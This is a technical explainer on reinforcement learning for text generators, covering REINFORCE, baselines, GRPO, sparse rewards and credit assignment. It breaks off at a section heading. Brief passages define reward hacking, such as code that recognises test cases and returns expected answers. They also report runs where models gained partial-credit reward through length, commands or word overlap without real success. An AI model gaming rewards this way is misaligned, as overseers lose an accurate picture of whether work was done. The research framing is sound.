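# Weaknesses of reinforcement learning for sequence generation: why reward-based training of translation and language models is hard to make reliable

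## How text generators are trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning for sequence generation is a way of training models that produce text. The model generates a translation, a summary or an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Translation researchers adopted this method in the mid-2010s, and developers now use much the same procedure to train chat assistants and models that solve mathematics problems and write code. It can raise scores considerably, but it is hard to make reliable, partly because useful rewards can be rare and the updates noisy, and partly because the score only approximates what people want from the text.

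### Predicting the next token

A text generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For an input $x$ (a question, say, or a sentence to translate) and the tokens produced so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text $y$ gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

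Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. So the model is a probability distribution over entire texts, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

Ordinary training uses reference texts: human translations for a translation model, existing writing of all kinds for a general language model. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which adds up how improbable the model found each token $y^*_t$ of the reference:

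$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

If the model gives the words of a three-word reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is $-\ln(0.5\times0.2\times0.9)\approx2.41$, and two thirds of that comes from the middle word. A training step raises all three probabilities and pushes hardest on the middle one. People often call this loss a token-level objective. Stahlberg (2019) points out in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* that it is equally a sequence-level one, since minimizing it is the same as maximizing the probability of the whole reference. Its distinguishing feature is that the model trains only on text somebody else wrote.

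### Exposure bias and the wrong yardstick

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with this way of training, and most later work on rewards for translation starts from them. They called one of the problems exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, which are taken from the reference (a practice called teacher forcing). In use, it has to predict from the words it has already generated. One bad word creates a context that training never covered, which makes the next prediction worse, and errors accumulate.

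How much this hurts is less clear. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) cites an argument that the effect is small when training data is plentiful. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) cites a hypothesis that the problem makes hallucinated translations more common when the input comes from an unfamiliar domain.

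The other complaint is that models are trained to predict the next correct word, while researchers judge the finished text. In translation, they have mostly judged it by BLEU, a metric that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002). For word sequences of each length from one to four, BLEU calculates the fraction of the translation's sequences that also occur in a reference translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers usually multiply it by 100.

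Take the reference "she sold the house last year" and the translation "she sold the house this year". It matches 5 of 6 single words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 four-word runs, so its BLEU is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4}\approx0.54$$

even though it has the year wrong. "Last year she sold her home" is a perfectly good translation, but it shares no three-word run with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. (Sentence-level implementations usually add some smoothing to avoid exact zeros.)

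Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize BLEU. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the output words unchanged, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero.

A simpler remedy for exposure bias alone is to feed the model some of its own words during training and keep the reference as the target. But this can teach the model to repeat words, as an example from Ranzato and colleagues shows. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the training step pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". A reward avoids this problem because it applies to the text the model produced.

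### From a score to a gradient

Let $R(x,y)$ be a sequence-level reward: a single number for a finished text. The aim is to maximize the average reward over texts that the policy itself generates,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ ten-word texts. The way out is to estimate the gradient from samples, and for that the gradient has to take the form of an average over the policy's own texts. The log-derivative trick puts it in that form. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\nabla_\theta p_\theta/p_\theta$, and therefore $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. Substituting,

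$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The last step uses the fact that the log of a product is a sum of logs. The algorithm samples a text, computes the direction in weight space that would make each of its tokens more likely, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. Each sampled text is called a rollout, and the update is called the policy gradient, or REINFORCE, after the algorithm Williams published in 1992. The derivation never differentiates $R$, which is just a number for a fixed text, so the reward can be a BLEU score, a person's rating, or the outcome of a software test.

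In practice the update uses a reward relative to some reference value $b$, the baseline. The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. The difference $A=R-b$ is the advantage: how much better this rollout did than one would expect. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, shows, subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient alone, provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled output:

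$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

What the baseline changes is the noise in individual updates.

### One update on three words

Suppose a German–English model receives "Das Haus brennt" and samples "the house burns". The reward is 0.7 and the baseline 0.4, so the advantage is 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each position has only three candidate words.

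A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The probability of a word is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Ranzato and colleagues give the gradient with respect to the logits. With a step size of 1, the logit of the sampled word rises by $A(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's current probability, and the logit of every other word falls by $A$ times its own probability.

| Sampled word | Alternatives | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
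| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | a (0.3), this (0.1) | 0.600 | +0.12 | 0.646 |
| house | home (0.3), building (0.2) | 0.500 | +0.15 | 0.557 |
| burns | stands (0.5), falls (0.3) | 0.200 | +0.24 | 0.265 |

The probability of the whole text rises from 0.060 to 0.095. At the last position, the probability of the wrong word "stands" falls from 0.5 to 0.449. "Stands" is still the most likely word, so the model would need to sample "burns" at least twice more before "burns" became more likely.

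With a reward of 0.1, the advantage would have been −0.3, and the same rule would have lowered the words' probabilities. "Burns" would have fallen to 0.148. "The" would have fallen to 0.552, although there was nothing wrong with it, because the reward is for the whole text and every word gets the same advantage. Without a baseline, even a reward of 0.1 would have raised the probabilities of all three words, though less strongly.

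(A real model does not have free-standing logits. They all depend on shared weights, so a step on this sentence also shifts the probabilities for other sentences, and real step sizes are far smaller.)

### Why training starts from imitation

Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE from a randomly initialized model and could not get it to converge in reasonable time. This is because a random policy over 10,000 words produces a particular ten-word sentence only once in $10^{40}$ tries on average. BLEU gives partial credit for inexact matches, but random word strings rarely earn any. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that none of the methods they tested can learn starting from a random policy, because it samples no translation with a non-zero reward.

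Ordinary training greatly narrows the choice of words a model is likely to produce. Ranzato and colleagues compared models by perplexity, roughly the number of words among which a model is undecided at each step. On one of their datasets, it was about 50 for a good language model and close to 10,000 for a random one. With a perplexity of 50, the chance of generating the ten-word sentence is still only about one in $10^{17}$, but texts close to it in meaning become common enough to sample.

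The MIXER algorithm moves gradually from imitation to reward. For translation, the best schedule began with 25 passes over the data using cross-entropy alone. For the next five passes, the model still imitated the reference for most of each sentence but generated the last three words itself and learned those from the reward. This portion then grew to the last six words, then the last nine, until REINFORCE covered the entire sentence. Mixing the two losses without this schedule was not enough to get training started.

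On about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, MIXER reached a BLEU of 20.73, against 17.74 for cross-entropy training. On headline writing, it raised ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output recovers, from 13.01 to 16.22. It is not obvious how much of these gains came from the reward. The simpler remedy from earlier, feeding in the model's own words without any reward, reached 20.12 on translation, about 80 percent of the improvement. On headlines it did slightly worse than cross-entropy training, so the reward seems to have mattered more there. Training the headline models on ROUGE-2 improved that metric but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80.

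Reward training has remained a second stage ever since. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* gives the noisiness of REINFORCE as a further reason, and Stahlberg adds the amount of computation, because the model has to generate text throughout training. Other methods of training on whole texts also come second, including minimum risk training, a relative of REINFORCE that weights several sampled translations at once. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) motivated this method with the same two complaints. According to Lambert, current language models first train on next-token prediction over large text collections, then on imitating good answers to instructions, and then on rewards.

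### GRPO: scoring rollouts against each other

The language models that made reward training famous mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which described a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, objected that this network is typically about as large as the policy and takes up memory accordingly. It is also hard to train, because usually only the last token receives a reward. The replacement was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ for the same prompt and lets the group supply the baseline:

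$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage, $A_i$. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

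In the full objective, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

$$\text{with}\quad\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

Training maximizes the expected average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group. The ratio $\rho$ compares the token's probability under the current weights with its probability under $p_{\text{old}}$, the weights that generated the rollouts. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so it is useful to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the two sets of weights differ, and the ratio corrects for this difference.

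Clipping limits how far a batch can push any one token's probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a rollout with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once its probability is more than 20 percent above the old value. In the three-word example, "burns" rose from 0.200 to 0.265, a ratio of 1.33, so a second step on that rollout would not push it further. When the advantage is negative, the push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if a token's probability has moved the wrong way, such as falling despite a positive advantage, the gradient still pushes it back. Clipping only matters when a batch is used for more than one step, because the ratio is exactly 1 on the first. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had no effect in that run.

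The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case the policy from a frozen reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reward training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a token that has gone from 0.1 to 0.2 it comes to 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of such drift; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question, while some later reasoning work, *AgentMath* (2025) among it, leaves the penalty out.

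### Where the reward comes from

Nothing in the mathematics depends on what produces $R$. In practice the choice matters a great deal.

| Reward | How the number arises | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference metric (BLEU, ROUGE) | Counts word overlap with a reference | A reference text for every input |
| Learned metric (BLEURT, COMET) | A neural network predicts human quality ratings | Past ratings, and usually a reference |
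| Quality estimation (QE) | A model scores the translation from the source text alone | Training data for the model, but no reference |
| Human rating | A person scores the output | A person's time for every rollout |
| Preference-trained reward model | A network predicts which of two outputs people would prefer | A stock of human comparisons |
| Verifier | A program matches the answer or runs tests | A task with a checkable result |

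A reference metric is easy to compute, but it needs reference texts that ordinary training could have used directly. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore see the real potential of reward training in translation where references are missing but some other signal of quality exists. Quality estimation and user ratings are two such signals. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, though, and even research on them often uses substitutes. Kiegeland and Kreutzer simulated ratings by computing BLEU against references that the model never received.

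Reward models get around the expense by asking people for a limited number of comparisons and generalizing from those. The usual recipe gives each output a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer output $a$ to output $b$ to

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Training fits the network's scores to the human judges' recorded choices. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, its predicted chance of being preferred is 73 percent. Only differences between scores are meaningful, which suits GRPO because it also compares outputs for the same prompt. The trained network can score every rollout the policy produces, including kinds of text that no human judge ever compared.

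A verifier is a program that gives a reward when a mathematics answer matches the known solution or generated code passes its tests, so it doesn't require a model of human preferences. Lambert treats training on these verifiable rewards as the newest of the main post-training methods. A verifier can still reward flawed output, such as a correct final answer reached by bad reasoning or code with a bug that the tests miss.

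Lambert calls the reward signal in preference training "at best a proxy objective", and researchers have names for the ways a proxy can fail. Overoptimization is continued training that raises the reward while the true quality of the text falls. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Degenerate output is obviously useless text, such as endless repetition, a copy of the source sentence, the wrong language or a few stray tokens.

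## Sparse rewards: when the samples carry no signal

A sequence-level reward comes only after the last token. Researchers often call such a reward sparse, but they also use the word for a reward that is zero for almost every text the model samples. A late reward slows learning because it doesn't show which words deserve the credit, whereas a reward that is almost always zero can stop learning altogether. BLEU comes late, but a trained translation model scores above zero on most sentences, so its samples differ in score and the update can favour the better ones. The test suite for a hard programming task comes just as late, and a weak model may never pass it.

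### Eight failures, no update

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem once in 100 tries, and GRPO samples 8 rollouts. The chance that all 8 fail is $0.99^8\approx0.92$. If they do, every reward and the group's mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Even with 64 rollouts, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.53.

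The larger group helps less than it appears to. If the same 64 rollouts were split across eight such problems in groups of 8, an average of 0.62 groups would contain at least one success, compared with 0.47 for the single group of 64. Grouping does not change the model's success rate of one in 100 rollouts.

A group in which every rollout succeeds also has zero advantage, though there the model has less left to learn. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous, when each succeeds with probability $p$:

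$$P(\text{no signal})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

At $p=0.5$ and $G=8$ this is under 1 percent. For a mixed group with $k$ successes and 0-or-1 rewards, they show that the first gradient step, leaving out the KL penalty, is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect rollouts. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 when half of the eight rollouts succeed, 0.33 when one does, and 0 when none does.

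A running-average baseline would still produce an update if the model had succeeded on other problems, because the baseline would be above zero and all eight failures would get a negative advantage. But that update only makes eight of an enormous number of wrong answers less likely, and it carries no information about the right one.

### Why more sampling does not fully solve it

So far this could be plain bad luck: with enough rollouts, a success turns up. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the difficulty goes deeper. Even the exact gradient, averaged over every text the model could produce, nearly vanishes when the rewards hardly vary. Writing $V(x)$ for the expected reward on input $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem is

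$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\Big(\operatorname{std}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output and $\gamma(x)$ is the largest amount by which a small change in the weights can move the logits. The right-hand side does not include the expected reward, so a model whose outputs all score badly has as small a gradient as one whose outputs all score well.

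The cause lies in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and it is easiest to see for an output of one token. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of token $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y}=p(y)\,\big(R(y)-V\big)$$

If all the likely tokens score about the same, the average $V$ is close to their score, so $R(y)-V$ is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely token may score far above the average, but its probability $p(y)$ is tiny. The product $p(y)(R(y)-V)$ is therefore small for every token.

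If the correct token has probability $p(y)=0.01$ and earns a reward of 1, while all other tokens earn 0, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that token's logit has magnitude $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$. The cross-entropy gradient has magnitude $1-0.01=0.99$, a hundred times as large, because differentiating the logarithm cancels the factor $p(y)$. If the probability drops to one in a million, the magnitude of the reward gradient drops to about one in a million, while that of the cross-entropy gradient stays close to 1.

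Changing the optimizer does not remove the problem. Razin and colleagues show that PPO has the same small gradient at the start of each round. Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so an input with little gradient still contributes little compared with the others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps somewhat, but not when a group has no successes. In Bay and Yearick's simplest case, a problem with a single adjustable logit and a very large group, it raises the gradient from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or from 0.0099 to 0.0995 at $p=0.01$.

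Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in practice, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets contained many inputs on which the model's outputs all scored about equally badly. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage that the model often continued instead of answering the question. Reward training changed the average reward of such inputs less than that of others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial spread of rewards and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for reward training and 0.05 for supervised training.

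That correlation could still reflect poor sampling rather than a vanishing gradient. To separate the two explanations, they built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first taught a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, and then rewarded one label. When the rewarded label was outside the learned set, reward training failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that reward training time grows at least as fast as $1/\text{std}^2$, while supervised training time is of order $\ln(1/\text{std})$. At a standard deviation of 0.01, those expressions are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants.

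### Accurate scores that barely differ

A learned reward model can also provide too little signal, even though it seldom gives two texts exactly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of texts correctly and still train the policy slowly if the scores are too close together.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with an existing reward model standing in for human judgement. They made a copy of this "true" reward that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. On a common scale, the copy's scores for the policy's outputs had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630, though they ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's output pairs correctly. The policy improved more slowly under the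 perfectly accurate copy than under less accurate models, even when judged by the true reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models also worked better than training on the true reward.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance alone and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though across only a handful of reward functions. The variance also depends on which texts the policy tends to write. In further experiments with public reward models, the best one differed from policy to policy, so an accuracy ranking is not enough to choose a reward model.

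### How often it happens

Several authors published figures in 2026 for how often GRPO groups carry no signal. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, counted these groups during training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, gives a figure from the logs of one run. Bay and Yearick calculated theirs from how often a fixed model solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts.

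| Source | Model and task | Rollouts per group | Without signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 200 short Python problems (MBPP) | 4 | 74% of groups |
| Yu and colleagues | Standard GRPO run on mathematics problems (MATH) | 8 | 59% of steps |
| Verma | A 32-billion-parameter model, competition mathematics | 8 | About 70% of steps |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics problems (Big-Math), calculated | 8 | 44% of groups |
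| Bay and Yearick | The same | 64 | 17% of groups |

The average success rate is a poor guide to these numbers. In the run by Singh and colleagues, 83 percent of responses earned nothing. If every problem had been equally hard throughout, about 47 percent of groups of four would have been unanimous. The measured 74 percent means that success was very uneven, across problems or over the course of the run. (For roughly the first 600 steps, the reward stayed at zero.)

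The problem does not necessarily fade as the model gets better. Yu and colleagues saw the share rise from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. Part of the reason may be that when the model has mastered a problem, every sample in the group is right.

Bay and Yearick call 11.2 percent of the problems in their data irreducible because the model solved them either never or always. The term is slightly too strong, since the model might solve some of the "never" problems if it were sampled more. With a success rate of 0.01 on a problem, a model has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts.

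A run can still be learning when a high share of its groups are empty. Verma was about to stop the 32-billion-parameter run because most steps showed a reward and a loss of exactly zero, but the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning. An earlier run that looked similar had failed, with the reward staying at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. It is therefore useful to check whether any groups are mixed. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that checkpoints with more all-fail problems perform worse, with a correlation of −0.86, but both quantities change as training goes on, so the correlation is weak evidence of causation.

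### A coding model that shrank to four tokens

Verma's worst case came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software repositories. A 14-billion-parameter model could run commands and edit files in a sandbox. It received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise. Verma trained all the model's weights on about 280 bugs, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Within 30 steps, the entropy of the model's choices fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, although the training job kept running normally.

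Verma's explanation is that the model, unable to succeed, retreated to a short and safe output. It cannot be the whole story. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a four-token failure scores the same as a long one, and a group of failures has zero advantage. The push more likely came from the few groups that did contain a success. The reward had climbed before the collapse, so there were some, and with so few of them a handful of lucky rollouts could steer the whole model. This was one author's run, and no control run isolates the cause. (Entropy collapse also happens where rewards are plentiful.)

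Later versions added a KL penalty, a clipping rule meant to preserve entropy, and partial credit. The sixth version was stable for 146 steps but still did not learn. Its average reward was 0.181, compared with 0.196 at step 16, and only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test. The partial credit rewarded length, commands run and edits made, which the model could produce without repairing anything. Several versions changed more than one setting at once, so it is hard to say which change made training stable. Verma concludes, for this setup only, that the model solved too few of these bugs for outcome rewards to work.

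### What the remedies cost

The best-supported remedy, which translation researchers adopted early on, is to do supervised training first. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues got an average training reward of 0.101 from reward training alone. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all lowered the reward. Supervised training followed by reward training reached 0.537. A shorter supervised stage, with 1 percent of the labelled inputs and 40 percent of the steps, was enough to reach 96 percent of the reward achieved with the full stage.

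Someone still has to write those examples, and too much training on them can make a model give nearly the same answer every time. Its groups of samples then tend to be all right or all wrong, and such groups provide no gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 percent of groups provided no gradient at the worst point of training.

Choosing problems of middling difficulty requires no worked examples. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, under a simplifying approximation, that GRPO's gradient is largest at a success rate of 0.5. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts at that rate give 95 percent of the average update that an unlimited group would give, while a success rate of 0.05 requires 69 rollouts. But estimating the success rate also uses rollouts, and the estimate goes out of date as the model improves.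 This selection also leaves out the hardest problems, at least until the model can sometimes solve them.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, selects prompts after sampling. Its dynamic sampling draws more prompts than a batch needs, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but it recovers nothing from the discarded groups and requires generating more text, which is usually the slowest part of training. At a success rate of 0.01, DAPO has to sample about 13 groups of 8 answers to find one mixed group. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 problems each reduced to a single adjustable probability, dynamic sampling raised success on the hardest problems fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling.

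Results on a real model were less encouraging. In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. GRPO scored 54.8 percent with 6 rollouts per problem and 54.7 with 12. DAPO, which discards groups without signal but also changes the clipping and the loss, scored 51.6. Discarding these groups may even remove something useful when a batch is reused for several updates. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that they are then "not just junk to delete", because they can pull the policy back towards the version that generated the batch.

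Partial credit breaks ties between failed samples by giving them different rewards. Suppose eight programs all fail, but pass 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 of ten tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the best program gets an advantage of +2.36 instead of the zero it would get from a pass-or-fail reward. However, the model may improve only the partial score. In another of Verma's runs, a search agent's score for word overlap with the correct answer held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma advises rewarding things like good formatting only when the answer is right. This stops the model from earning that reward with wrong answers, but the reward can then no longer separate one failure from another.

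Another option is to give each token its own signal. Yu and colleagues compare each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. When every sample in a group fails, their method roughly lowers the probability of tokens that have become more likely than they were under the reference. When every sample succeeds, it raises the probability of those tokens. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.1 to 22.9 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 27.1 to 30.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method also changes other parts of GRPO, and the runs used a single random seed. In an all-fail group, the choice of which tokens to penalise is only a guess based on how the policy has drifted, because there is no new evidence about which tokens were wrong.

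Hints, by contrast, can turn some failures into successes. Singh and colleagues had a second model criticize the policy's first attempt before the policy tried again. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO alone reached 36.6 percent, a fixed critic raised this to 39.6, and a critic trained to improve the second attempt raised it to 46.6. This approach requires training a second model and generating extra text for every problem.

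Lu and colleagues help the model with hard problems by adding an instruction to the prompt. When the model solves a problem at most once in six tries, a search procedure repeatedly rewrites the instruction, keeping the versions that lead to more correct answers. The model generates its rollouts with the instruction, but the update raises or lowers their probability given the original problem alone, so the model learns to solve the problem without the instruction. The search uses about two extra rollouts per problem in each pass over the data. Accuracy reached 63.0 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for GRPO with a matching 8 rollouts. A single round of rewriting, without the search, reached only 50.4 percent. Training on text generated under a different prompt is also risky, so they ignore tokens whose probability differs too much between the two prompts. Without this filter, training went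 about as well for most of the run and then collapsed.

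## Noisy gradients and the problem of assigning credit

A single update can point the wrong way even when every rollout earns a different and accurate reward, because training estimates the policy gradient from a few sampled texts. The variance of the estimate measures how widely it scatters around its true average from one set of samples to the next. Sparse rewards are a separate problem. When every sampled reward is zero, the estimate has no variance, but it also carries no information. A dense reward does carry information, but extracting it may take a great many samples.

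### Ten against nine

Take a model with only two possible outputs, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. A earns a reward of 10 and B earns 9, so training should make A slightly more likely. Without a baseline, the single-sample gradient on A's logit is

$$\text{A sampled: } 10\times(1-0.5)=5\qquad\qquad \text{B sampled: } 9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$$

The mean is 0.25, which is the correct gradient, but the standard deviation is 4.75, 19 times as large. Half of all single-sample updates make the better output less likely. Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so reducing it to the size of the mean takes 361 samples.

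Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 makes the advantages +0.5 and −0.5. The gradient is then $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for A and $-0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$ for B, so every sample gives the correct value.

Subtracting a baseline removes the part of the reward that all outputs share, but the gradient estimate usually still depends on which output the model samples. For example, if three equally likely outputs have rewards of 10, 9 and 8 and the baseline is 9, the estimated gradient on the best output's logit is 0.67, 0 or 0.33, depending on which output is sampled, while the true value is 0.33.

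### One number for a thousand tokens

Longer outputs make the gradient noisier, because all the tokens share one advantage even though only a few of them may have decided the outcome. Working out which tokens decided it is the credit assignment problem. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) estimated a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem after each step of its written solution by having the model finish from that point many times. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

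This gives a natural definition of credit. Let the value of a partial text be the expected reward if the policy continues from there. The credit for a step is then the value after it minus the value before it. Here is an invented solution that ends with the right answer:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit for the step | Sequence-level advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Before starting) | 0.30 | | |
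| Restates the problem | 0.30 | 0 | +0.70 |
| Finds the key substitution | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.70 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.70 |
| Notices the slip and answers | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.70 |

The credits add up to 0.70, the advantage of the whole text. But the sequence-level update rewards the slip as strongly as the substitution. If the model had not corrected the slip, every step, including the substitution, would have had an advantage of −0.30.

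*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) made this complaint about MIXER early on. The complaint is fair, but the gradient is still correct on average. Restating the problem does not affect success, so the pushes for and against it cancel over many rollouts. The more irrelevant tokens there are, the more rollouts this takes, because each token adds its own random push. In the simplest case, the variance from these pushes grows in proportion to their number.

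### Cheap baselines

A running average of past rewards takes very little compute, but it gives every prompt the same baseline. If rewards average 0.9 for answers to an easy question and 0.1 for answers to a hard one, the running average might be near 0.5. An answer to the easy question that earns 0.8 is then below average for that question but still gets an advantage of about +0.3.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used a baseline specific to each input. The model generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every position. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so a sampled caption becomes more likely only if it scores higher than what the model would normally output. This requires one extra generation per input and no extra network, and it leaves the average gradient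 unchanged.

They trained on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human ones, and ran each method with four random seeds. REINFORCE scored 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical baseline. The same kind of model scored about 98 before reward training, so even the noisiest version achieved most of the improvement. The self-critical gradient had much higher variance than the learned-baseline gradient during the first pass over the data, when most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) later reduced the variance by replacing the greedy baseline.

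### Learned critics trade noise for bias

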